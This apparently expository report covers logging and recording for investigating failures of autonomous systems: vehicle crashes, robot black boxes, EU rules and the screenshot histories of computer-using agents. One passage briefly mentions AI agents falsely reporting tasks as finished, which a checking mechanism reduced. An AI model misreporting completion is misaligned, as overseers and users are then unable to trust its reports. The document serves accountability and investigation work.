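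Regulators' understanding of the crash depended on which parts of it they saw or heard about. Within seconds of the impact, the taxi sent its remote assistance staff a three-second video that covered only the collision. Fortune (2024) reports that in its early messages to some regulators, Cruise mentioned only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman and left out the dragging. On 3 October, Cruise shared a video with officials. Three weeks later, according to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits, in part because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise did mention the dragging in the formal report it sent to NHTSA within 30 days.

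Recording length matters a great deal in a case like this. The UN's 7-second window for images would have shown the taxi setting off again and most of the dragging, but it would have ended 1.8 seconds before the taxi came to rest.

### Crashes with less perception data

Investigators had less evidence in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane in Mountain View, California. The car entered the wedge of road surface between the motorway and a diverging ramp and hit a crash cushion in front of the concrete barrier. The driver died.

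CollisionWeek (2020) describes what NTSB learned from a memory card in the car. For much of the last ten seconds before the crash, the Tesla was following about 83 feet (25 metres) behind another vehicle. It began to steer left 5.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 560 feet (171 metres) from the attenuator. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the system had lost the lane lines and begun to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it registered a "right high-confidence lane line" while the car was nearly in the middle of the gore.

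From these entries, investigators could infer with some confidence that the software treated the gore as a lane. They had much less evidence of why it did not brake for the attenuator. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, which would happen whether the software never detected the attenuator or detected something there and treated it as harmless. In its probable cause statement, the NTSB attributed the steering into the gore to "system limitations", a term that could cover many different failures.

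As part of the same investigation, NTSB reviewed an earlier Autopilot crash in Culver City, California. In January 2018, a Tesla hit a fire engine parked on a motorway after the vehicle ahead of the Tesla changed lanes. The Tesla issued a collision warning about half a second before impact, so its software had registered an obstacle by then. The warning does not establish how much earlier the sensors had picked up the fire engine, or whether the software had discounted those readings.

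Even a short record of detections can add a lot to a reconstruction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford with the partial automation system BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night. In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, a module in the Ford saved five entries a second for the two seconds before impact. Each entry gave the distance to the nearest vehicle in the Ford's path, whether that vehicle was moving, and the system's confidence in the detection on a scale from 0 to 5.

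At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before the impact, the module recorded a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right. NTSB concluded that this was probably a car that had just swerved around the stationary one. For the next second or so, the module recorded no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds before the impact, it recorded a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead with a confidence of 0, below the 5 required for automatic braking.

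The module also saved one camera image a second, and the image from one second before the impact shows the stationary car, but the forward camera system registered no threat. NTSB therefore thought it most likely that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar alone, and that the software did not rate a radar signal as reliable enough to brake. This is an inference, but it is based on a recorded detection and a recorded confidence level, and the published accounts of the Tesla crashes contain neither kind of record.

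The two-second recording was also too short for NTSB to establish when the car ahead had swerved, so it could not tell how long the stationary car had been in the Ford's line of sight. The images, at 120 by 160 pixels, were too coarse to show whether the stationary car's rear lights were on.

In the other crash, in San Antonio, Texas, the same kind of module recorded nothing. Ford suggested a power failure, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and NTSB never found the reason. Data from the airbag module showed that automatic braking was available but that the car had not requested it. NTSB took this to mean that the system had detected no hazard ahead. The Philadelphia data suggest reading that conclusion narrowly. The car in that crash also requested no braking, although its software had detected the stationary vehicle, if only at the last moment and with no confidence.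 The absence of a braking request shows only that the software did not assess anything as a sufficient threat, so it may still have detected something.

Ford had recorded all of this voluntarily. The United States has no federal requirement to record how partial automation systems operate or what they detect.

### Waymo's cases in 2026

The Philadelphia report is unusual in publishing detections entry by entry. The NTSB is also investigating driverless Waymo taxis, and its preliminary reports from March 2026 contain much less about perception.

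On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the taxi and from a school camera. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road, passing between that car and a large vehicle in front of it. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. NTSB does not say when the taxi detected the girl or how it classified her.

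According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo stated that the taxi "immediately detected" the girl and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The speed is easy to check against recordings of the vehicle's motion. Checking "immediately" is harder because it requires knowing when some part of the girl first became visible to a sensor and when the software first registered an object there. Waymo's description would be fair if the gap was a tenth of a second, but in a one-second gap the taxi would have travelled more than 7 metres.

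Eleven days earlier, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo taxi acted partly on information from a person. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while children were boarding.

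Judging by the question, the software had detected something that might be a school bus but had not determined whether its signals were on. An investigator who looked only at the taxi's sensor data and object list would miss the decisive input, the assistant's reply. To explain that reply, the investigator would need to know which images the assistant saw and how clearly they showed the lights.

Such diagnoses need to be right because they determine what a company repairs. Waymo had already recalled its taxis in December 2025 to update the software that handles school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it.

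### What company crash reports can support

The NTSB investigates only a handful of these crashes. For the rest, the main public source is the reports that companies have had to send to NHTSA since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Each report has standard fields and usually a short narrative written by the company.

A Waymo narrative from September 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, has a typical level of detail. An SUV crossed several lanes at high speed and hit the taxi head-on. The narrative covers the directions of travel, lanes, points of contact, damage and injuries. Its only information about perception is that the taxi "began to slow to yield to the SUV". This implies that the software had detected the SUV, but the narrative omits when it did so, how it classified the SUV and what path it predicted.

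Narratives of this kind describe outwardly visible events, which is enough to answer some questions. Espeland (2026) presented an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes in which analysts determined the type of crash and what the vehicles were doing beforehand. Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had people read the narratives and decide whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

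In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) used a language model to analyze 2,168 incident reports from 2021 to 2025. For each report, the model had to decide whether the automated vehicle had contributed, name the main cause, and pick the part of the driving system that had failed. It attributed 1,245 incidents to perception and 149 to planning, together 64% of the total. The abstract reports that five experts confirmed 86% accuracy "in attributing AV system failures".

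The 86% is the accuracy in judging whether the automated vehicle was responsible at all, so it doesn't support the 64%, which is about which subsystem failed. Accuracy on that question was 46%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way because the experts reviewed 50 cases. The test was also lenient, since the five experts came from the researchers' own group and an answer counted as correct if even one of them accepted it.

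Missing information is the deeper difficulty. When reviewers tried to name the failed subsystem, they judged that up to 68% of the cases lacked the context for a definite answer. The model had no good way to report this. The published instructions let it answer "insufficient info" when asked whether the vehicle contributed, but not when asked which subsystem failed. If it blamed the system, it had to choose perception, planning, one of a few other parts, or "none".

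Silva and colleagues also scored a crude method that always gives the most common answer in the full set of incidents. For the failed subsystem, that answer is perception, which the model chose in 57% of all incidents. The reviewers' judgments supported it in only 22% of the cases they reviewed, or about 11 of 50. The scoring gave no credit when a report had too little detail, so the gap between 57% and 22% doesn't prove that the other incidents had other causes. But if the 50 cases are as representative as the researchers intended, most of the model's perception answers go beyond what experts could confirm from the same text.

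The Tempe crash suggests that longer narratives would not fully solve this. A typical company account would say that a pedestrian with a bicycle entered the car's lane at night and that the car hit her at 39 mph. A reader would naturally guess "perception failure" and be partly correct, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. But the software also discarded her tracking history when it predicted her path, and then withheld braking by design. An analyst with the full log would still have to decide which of these to count as the primary cause.

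Crash reporting is also uneven. NTSB found that Tesla accounted for about 85% of all reported incidents with partial automation, while nine other carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. Much of the difference probably reflects how companies find out about crashes. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmit, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum post. The CRASH study then had to drop reports with missing or redacted narratives, leaving only 352 of 2,582 driver-assistance cases. Waymo supplied nearly half of all the remaining incidents, so the 64% largely describes how the model read the narratives of a few robotaxi companies.

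## Recorders for robots

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed a robot equivalent of the flight data recorders that large aircraft have carried since 1958. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal status. They called it ethical because they thought putting a robot among people without one would be irresponsible.

The recorder runs all the time and overwrites its oldest data when the memory is full. This suits robots better than a recorder triggered by an impact, because a robot can do harm without hitting anything. For example, a care robot might fail to notice that someone has fallen, which would not set off a crash sensor.

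*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the recorder should hold for Pepper, a humanoid robot designed to talk with people. Pepper has 20 motors and 25 sensors, including four microphones and two colour cameras. The recorder would sample camera images, sound, accelerometer readings and touches on Pepper's chest screen. It would also store the control software's movement commands, the actual joint positions, whatever Pepper said or displayed, its location, its battery level, its internet connection and the high-level decisions of its AI.

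For speech, the recorder would ideally keep both the raw sound and the speech recogniser's transcript. Suppose a user says "stop" and Pepper keeps moving. If the sound is clear but the transcript reads "shop", the recogniser made the mistake. If the transcript is correct, the investigator should look at the decision software. For vision, the list includes camera images but not the output of the software that interprets them.

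### The 2022 draft standard

The RoboTIPS research project, run from Bristol and Oxford, built trial recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, as Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) recounts. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, then published a draft open standard. It defines one record that identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and one that gives the number and dates of the stored entries. All other records hold operating data. Each has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the contents that helps to reveal corrupted data. The main fields are:

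| Field | Content | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| camF | Camera number and a JPEG still | Captured input |
| micI | Microphone number and a sound clip | Captured input |
| irSe, tchS | Infrared and touch readings | Captured input |
| txtC | A typed command, or a spoken one converted to text | Delivered input, or internal representation if spoken |
| decC | A four-digit decision code, with an optional reason | Result of the decision |
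| actD | The value demanded of a motor | Requested action |
| actV | The motor's actual value | Action as carried out |

In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The same record includes readings from eight infrared sensors, two at 0.23 and 0.15 and the other six at 0.05, so an investigator can check the stated reason against the sensor data. That check is much harder for a robot that steers by camera, because the words "obstacle detected" next to a photograph of a cluttered kitchen don't identify the obstacle.

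The recorder may not have saved a camera image from the right moment. The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor values every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres between two images and could cross a room without appearing in either. The long interval saves space. At 307,200 bytes per image, the size in the draft's sample log, one image every 10 seconds takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day, while ten images a second would take about 265 gigabytes.

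The draft leaves much to the maker, including the hardware and the meaning of the decision codes. In the operating records, only the robot's clock time and the bookkeeping fields are compulsory, so a recorder could comply without storing any sensor readings. The draft has no dedicated field for detected objects or the control software version. Makers can put these in fields reserved for their own use, but investigators would then need the maker's help to read them. The draft also has no rule for protecting the data after an accident, so a robot that keeps running will eventually overwrite them.

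Winfield and colleagues hope robots could use the record to answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge this would break one of their design rules, that data should flow only from the robot to the recorder so that the recorder can't influence the robot.

### Logging messages in practice

Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. A camera program might publish images on one topic, and a detector might publish the objects it finds on another. A logging program can subscribe to both and store captured inputs and internal representations without changes to the programs that produce them.

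*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder of this kind, built for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. It is a small separate computer designed to have its own power supply. A configuration file lists the topics to record, the variables in each message and the maximum number of messages to store per second. The recorder also receives data from sources other than ROS, such as the network that connects the motors. Each source has a filter that can drop readings that have barely changed and converts the rest to a common format.

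These choices save space but can remove evidence. If a detector publishes ten lists a second and the recorder stores only one, a person who appears on the lists for half a second may be missing from the record. If the recorder drops unchanged distance readings, a gap could mean either that nothing moved or that the sensor had failed. The hospital robots have a separate monitor that checks whether each laser scanner is still sending messages. Storing the monitor's results with the readings would distinguish the two cases.

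Timestamps need similar care because the recorder uses a message's own timestamp if it has one, and otherwise the time on the recorder's clock. Suppose a robot's bumper touches a patient at 12.00 seconds, but the bumper's message has no timestamp and the recorder stamps it at 12.08. The robot reacts to the contact with a stop command, which its control program stamps at 12.05. The log then shows the stop command before the contact, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the robot had seen the patient and tried to stop in time. Clocks can also disagree, so every operating record in the 2022 draft standard includes both the robot's time and the recorder's time.

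The prototype stores its data on a memory card. Mitrevski and colleagues suggest a larger drive if the recorder has to store camera images, because the available space determines how often the recorder must overwrite old data or copy it elsewhere. They planned for each robot to copy its data to a central server when it returned to charge.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

RoboTIPS also staged accidents to find out how useful such records are. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and investigators who didn't know the script tried to establish what had happened. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated accident from February 2024 involving an exoskeleton, in this case a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things.

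In the story, a warehouse worker named Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the machine's extra strength, and Paul denies it. Paul then returns to work alone, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself with his hands. His manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

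The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Four came from sensors that measure the electrical activity of the wearer's upper-arm muscles, and two were the decision signals that activate the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

The log was most useful for the second accident, which was Paul's. All the logged values fell to zero when it happened, and the two investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, since the organisers had disconnected it. The log therefore supported Paul's account over his manager's theory.

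Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but they recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal because a row of zeros could equally come from a faulty recorder. The second assessment is more convincing because the exoskeleton sent its data to a laptop over Bluetooth, and a lost connection might have produced the same zeros, depending on how the laptop handled missing data. The witnesses' accounts make a power failure more likely, since Paul said his arms had frozen and the paramedic found the exoskeleton too stiff to move.

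The investigators also concluded, presumably from the testimony, that the power failed while Paul was lifting a box. That matched the story, but for safety the organisers had cut the power when he was not moving one. The elbow torque just before the zeros might have shown whether his arms were carrying a load.

The scuffle remained unresolved. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggests that Paul did not push Mike, but a real fault that day had prevented the recorder from saving the muscle readings. The exoskeleton uses those readings as input to estimate the wearer's intended movement. Without them, the investigators had low confidence in their conclusion. Even a complete log might not have been enough, because a quick shove can fall between samples taken one second apart, and someone who pushes with a shoulder may hardly bend the elbow.

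Afterwards, the investigators said the data had been hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert, and that a tool to plot or play back the readings would have helped. They also wished they had looked at the log before the interviews, so they could have asked more specific questions. But they saw a risk in starting with the log, because it can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. No second team investigated the same accident without the log, so the exercise doesn't show how much the log improved the result.

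### What a VLA's recorder needs

Four-digit decision codes suit a robot that chooses between a limited number of actions, such as turning left or stopping. A vision-language-action model (VLA) often computes a sequence of several dozen small movements from a single set of images, so its recorder should make an entry each time the model runs.

| What to store | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
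| Every camera view as the model received it | The robot's arm may hide an object from the head camera while the wrist camera has a clear view |
| The time each image was taken | A frozen camera keeps delivering an old image that looks normal |
| The full instruction | "Pick up the cup" and "pick up the blue cup" make different objects the right choice |
| Joint positions and other readings given to the model | The model may have had a wrong position for its own hand |
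| Model version, settings and any random starting values | A re-run may otherwise produce different movements |
| The whole sequence of movements, and which steps the robot carried out | The robot may have replaced the rest of the sequence with a newer one |

Frozen cameras are a realistic concern. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests how vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail when a camera goes dark or gets stuck on one image. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) looks for signs of failure in a robot's movements alone. A recorder that stored only movements would need much less storage, but an investigator who saw that the movements had become erratic still wouldn't know what the robot was reacting to.

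Storing all the images is feasible. If a model receives three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels five times a second, the uncompressed images take up about 8 gigabytes an hour, so a one-terabyte drive would hold roughly 120 hours. If each run of the model produces 50 steps for 14 joints, at 4 bytes per value, the movements add only 50 megabytes an hour. The recorder should also keep some images at the camera's full resolution, because the small ones can't show whether the camera captured a detail that was then lost in scaling.

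VLAs and humanoid robots seem to have no published equivalent of the 2022 draft standard. Recent proposals are more general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) argues that robot data should stay linked to the robot's body, task, environment, observations, actions and outcome. This proposal is meant to produce data for research and evaluation, but an accident investigator would want almost the same information.

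*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes TRACE, a framework that logs the reasons for every decision. In one test, it detected a worker 1.5 metres away and stopped the robot. According to the paper, outside auditors could compare the log entries with the safety specification without access to the model. As with a car's object list, auditors would still need the sensor data to check whether an entry was correct and complete.

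### The European recording duty

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires some robots sold in the EU to be able to record data on their safety decisions. The requirement applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires makers to enable "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems once the machine is on the market or in use. The data must be kept for one year after collection, and may be used only to show that the machine conforms to the annex, following a reasoned request from a competent national authority.

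The clause applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving". A VLA learns during training, but if its parameters stay fixed after sale, its maker could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves.

The duty also covers only software with a safety function. In a warehouse robot, a VLA might pick up boxes while a separate program stops the arm when somebody comes close. The clause would probably cover the program that stops the arm but not the VLA, even if the VLA injured someone by dropping a box. The clause also does not specify a format or a sampling rate, or require camera images, so a maker could plausibly argue that an entry such as "person at 1.5 metres, stop" is enough.

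Another clause in the same section requires a log of software interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded, and the log must remain available for five years. Two years after an accident, an investigator might be able to find out which version of the safety software was running but not what it had decided. The regulation excludes cars, machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and many household appliances, which might include some home robots.

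The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was due to add further logging rules. Its logging article, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks. But in July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the act's directly applicable high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements will move into the Machinery Regulation. The replacement rules must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendment.

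Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise this delay on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and leaves no record to show the driver whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They also write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations at present. They overlook the recording clause, which applies well before 2028 and could cover such a forklift. However, the clause would not entitle the driver to see the data, and it might not require enough detail to distinguish a sensor fault from an AI error.

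The replacement rules may also cover fewer systems than the unions want. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended solely for automation or convenience doesn't qualify. The forklift's emergency braking would clearly qualify, but a VLA that its maker sells only for stacking boxes might not.

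## Recording what a computer-using agent was shown

A computer-using agent needs no extra sensors to record its inputs, because the program that runs it already handles every screenshot, message and click. But the program often sends the model a smaller image and a shorter history than it has on disk, so a log that keeps only the fuller versions can mislead readers about what the model saw.

### The record of one step

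In the printer cartridge example, the agent placed an order with a subscription box still ticked. An investigator needs several items to reconstruct the step in which the agent clicked "Place order".

| What to store | Place in the chain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size screenshot | Captured input | Whether the ticked box was on the screen |
| Image after scaling and cropping | Delivered input | Whether the tick was still visible |
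| Interface tree or page structure, if the model received one | Delivered input | Whether the text listed the box as ticked |
| Instruction and retained history | Delivered input | Whether the model still had the page with the subscription terms |
| The model's complete output | Chosen action and any perception report | Whether the model mentioned the box, and where it meant to click |
| The action as carried out | Action | Whether the click landed where the model intended |
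| The screen afterwards | Result | Whether the order went through, and with what in it |

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record to compare seven agents on web and phone tasks with pop-ups, delays and other disturbances. Each record has fields for the input, the observation before the action, the action, its result, the observation afterwards and the output. It covers one cycle of the agent's own loop, which may include several clicks.

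In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) also count the foreground app and the input focus as part of what an agent observes. The focus determines which field receives typed text, but it often shows only as a thin cursor that is easy to lose when the image is shrunk. Coati is an agent that runs as an app on an Android phone. It compares the pixels and text around the target before and after a tap, because Android's confirmation means only that the phone accepted the tap. When the model reports that a task is finished, Coati checks the report against its own records. In tests on 116 tasks, these checks cut false reports of completion by about a third.

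### When the stored screenshot is sharper than the model's

Models accept images only up to a certain size. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the limits for Claude 4.6 models are 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. For Claude Opus 4.7, they are 2,576 pixels and 3.75 million. Anthropic's servers silently shrink larger images, so the guide advises developers to shrink screenshots themselves and suggests 1,280 by 720 pixels as a starting point for the 4.6 models.

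Suppose the checkout page fills a screen of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, and the controlling program halves the screenshot's width and height. A small label beside the ticked box, "renews monthly", has lower-case letters 6 pixels tall, which shrink to 3 pixels in the smaller image. A lower-case "e" needs about five rows of pixels, because it has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them. With only three rows, the strokes blur into grey. The model might guess the words from their length and position, but it cannot reliably read them.

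The model then finds the order button at (1000, 600) in the small image. The program converts this position back to the real screen:

$$x_{\text{screen}} = 1000 \times \frac{2560}{1280} = 2000, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = 600 \times \frac{1440}{720} = 1200$$

The label "renews monthly" became unreadable before the image reached the model. If the program logged only the original screenshot, where the label is easy to read, an investigator might conclude that the agent had read it and ignored it. A larger image or a close-up of the form would fix the problem, but training the model to pay more attention to subscription terms would do little good.

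The coordinates can mislead in a similar way. If the log pairs the full-size screenshot with the model's own coordinates, (1000, 600) falls near the middle of the page, and the agent seems to have clicked a product photo. The step record should include both sets of coordinates, or at least the size of the image each set refers to.

The model may also receive a different image from the one the program sent. If the program sends the full 2,560 by 1,440 screenshot to a Claude 4.6 model, Anthropic's servers have to shrink it to about 1,430 by 804 pixels or less, and the program never handles the smaller version. Opus 4.7 could accept the same file at full size, because its 3.69 million pixels are within that model's limit. Two identical log entries can therefore describe cases where the models received different images, so the investigator needs to know the model version and the limits that applied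 to it. OpenAI lets developers set a screenshot's level of detail to "original", but warns that images exceeding a model's limits can still be resized, so "original" in a log is weak evidence that the model received every pixel.

A stored screenshot can also show less than the model saw. Claude models can zoom in on part of the screen before clicking, and a close-up of the checkout form might have made the label readable. A log that leaves out these close-ups would make the agent's mistake look more excusable than it was. Sometimes the screenshot the model receives is itself incomplete. Anthropic gives the example of drop-down menus that the operating system draws outside the area a browser screenshot covers, so a person at the computer would see them but the model would not.

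In some systems, the model receives no screenshots. Wu and colleagues' software saves screenshots before and after each action where it can, regardless of what the agent uses as input. Of the seven agents they ran, OpenManus worked only from messages and the text output of its tools, while WebVoyager received an annotated screenshot and the text of the page's elements. If a screenshot stored with an OpenManus run shows a large banner covering the page, the model never saw how the banner looked, although its text input may have included the banner's wording. The saved images are suitable for helping to evaluate the runs, which is why Wu and colleagues kept them, but an investigator who took them for the agent's input would misunderstand what it had to work with.

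### Screens that drop out of the history

Long tasks create a further difference because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models process text and images, and that well under 100 screenshots, along with instructions and other text, can fill a 200,000-token limit.

One solution is to replace old screenshots with a placeholder such as "[Image omitted]". Anthropic suggests letting screenshots accumulate until there are more than 28, then replacing 25 at once. If each step adds one screenshot, the model receives all 28 at step 28 but only four at step 29. If the tenth screenshot showed the subscription terms, an agent placing the order at step 28 would still have that screenshot in its input, but not at step 29.

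It's risky to work out afterwards which screenshots the program still sent once it had replaced older ones. In Anthropic's description, the oldest 25 are replaced, which at step 29 would leave screenshots 26 to 29. But its sample code keeps the first screenshot and replaces numbers 2 to 26. Someone who relied on the description would reconstruct the wrong history, so each step record should list the images the program actually sent.

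Another solution is to have a model summarise the conversation, then continue from the summary and a few recent screenshots. In its sample prompt for this, Anthropic asks for the user's instructions word for word, the actions taken, any errors and the current state of the page. A summary that followed the prompt could still read "reached checkout, address filled in" and omit the ticked box. The summary is a perception report that becomes delivered input for every later step, and the model may no longer have the image that would correct a mistake in it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which such methods preserved on average only 17% of users' constraints. An instruction like "don't sign up for anything" could be lost this way.

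Anthropic can also do the summarising on its own servers. The developer's program may then still hold the complete conversation after the model has stopped receiving it, so a log of the local copy would show a page of terms that the model no longer had. Anthropic recommends cutting the local copy to match, but this destroys evidence unless the program has saved the earlier messages elsewhere.

*CausalCache* (Luo, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that keeps a one-line summary of every past step and can restore a few old screenshots. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, restoring some screenshots raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points compared with summaries alone.

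In the paper's main example, the agent has to text an order number that it saw earlier in a shopping app. When it receives only the latest screenshots, the one showing the number is not among them, and it types the wrong number. When the program replaces one recent screenshot with the older one, the agent succeeds. On phone tasks that spanned several apps, the agent succeeded in 30.6% of attempts when four images were chosen this way, compared with 19.4% when it received the four latest. On tasks within one app, the two methods performed about equally well. A missing image is therefore a plausible explanation when an agent misquotes something from another app, but a less plausible one when everything it needed was still on the screen.

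This kind of memory also complicates the record. The agent first proposes an action based on the latest images. If a separate program then swaps in an older image, the model proposes an action again, and the agent carries out the second proposal. A log that kept only the first set of images would link the action to the wrong input.

### Linking the click to the screen behind it

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the controlling program write a record each time information moves, for example from the screen to the model or from the full history to a summary. The observation record would include a hash of the screenshot, which changes if anyone alters a pixel, and a list of the regions that a screen-reading program found in the image, such as buttons and text fields. The action record would give the clicked element or coordinates and link back to that observation. When the program shortens the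 history, a third kind of record would list the user constraints it kept or dropped and link to the full transcript. Each record would also include the hash of the one before it, which makes later tampering easier to detect.

The link back matters because common formats link an action to the screen that followed it. OpenAI's interface gives each set of actions an identifier, and the developer's program returns the next screenshot under the same identifier. In the purchase, the screenshot with the matching identifier might show "Thank you for your order". To find the screen the model based its click on, the investigator would have to go back to the previous exchange, and perhaps further if the model also relied on older images.

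Such a link shows which screenshot the model had received, but not whether the screenshot influenced the click. The list of regions needs similar caution because a separate program produces it. It is like an object list from a detector that a car's driving network doesn't use.

A hash takes up very little space, but an image can't be recovered from it, so the program must store the image as well. Shah and Kathrotia estimate about half a megabyte of text records for a thousand transfers, compared with hundreds of megabytes or more for full screenshots. If the agent was shown a copy at half the width and height, that copy has a quarter of the pixels, so storing it alongside the original should add roughly a quarter to the image storage. The copy would need its own hash, since the original's hash can't verify it.

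Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 120 runs with deliberately inserted faults. The step that caused the fault could be identified from the complete records in 98.3% of runs, compared with 48.3% from the same records without the links between pieces of information and 16.7% from a log of tool calls alone. However, they had designed the records to expose faults like these, such as dropped constraints and reused approvals. None of the faults involved an unreadable or missing screenshot, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that agents working through web pages and desktops still need broader testing.

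### What current tools keep

Commercial tools save different parts of this record. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building business agents. Cua is a developer toolkit with two kinds of log. Cua's *Tracing API* describes a trace, which records operations on the computer, and a trajectory, which records the agent's turns.

| Record | Screenshots | Interface structure | Reasoning and model messages |
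|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's advanced log | For each step, kept for 7 days by default | Not listed | Reasoning messages appear in a separate transcript |
| OpenAI's interface | The developer's program has to save them | The same | The developer's program has to save them |
| Cua trace | After clicks, typing and key presses | Optional, off by default | No |
| Cua trajectory | One per turn | No | Yes |

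Copilot Studio's advanced log has three levels of detail: "All data", which is the default, "Data without screenshots", and "Minimal", which currently does the same as the second level. Administrators can keep the log for up to about 64 years, or forever, but the default is one week. Under that default, if the cartridge buyer first notices the subscription when the next month's charge appears, the advanced log will be gone. According to Microsoft, the separate transcripts contain screenshots and basic logs whatever these settings are, so an investigator should ask for those too. The product's "session replay" lets the user page through the stored screenshots rather than running the agent again. Microsoft's list of logged items does not include the scaled image or the history that the model received.

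OpenAI's interface provides the identifiers needed for a good record, but developers have to do most of the recording themselves. In its guide, OpenAI advises keeping screenshots in memory, so they may be lost when the program ends. Continuing an old conversation restores the messages but not the browser session, so an investigator can't use it to return to the checkout page.

OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts to operate the computer. A script can read the page, repeat actions and choose between them before it returns anything to the model. Suppose a script contains the rule "if the total is under £30, place the order". The script checks the total, and the model may receive it only after the purchase. The log therefore needs to include the script and the values it read from the page, as well as the text and images it returned.

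Grouped actions create a similar gap. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a Claude model can request several actions in one response, and only screenshots and zooms have to return an image. The program can reply "OK" to the rest. If the model asks to click the quantity field, type 1 and then click "Place order", there may be no screenshot between these actions. In that case, the model didn't see one either, so the record of its input can be complete even though an investigator can't see what each click hit.

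Running both of Cua's logs at once is better for an investigation, because the trace gives precise times and the trajectory gives the model's reasoning and the calls to the model. A trace saves typed text, which may include passwords, but for privacy it stores only the length of the clipboard's contents. The clipboard entry therefore looks the same whether an agent copied the right eight-digit order number or a wrong one of the same length.

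### Pixels and objects

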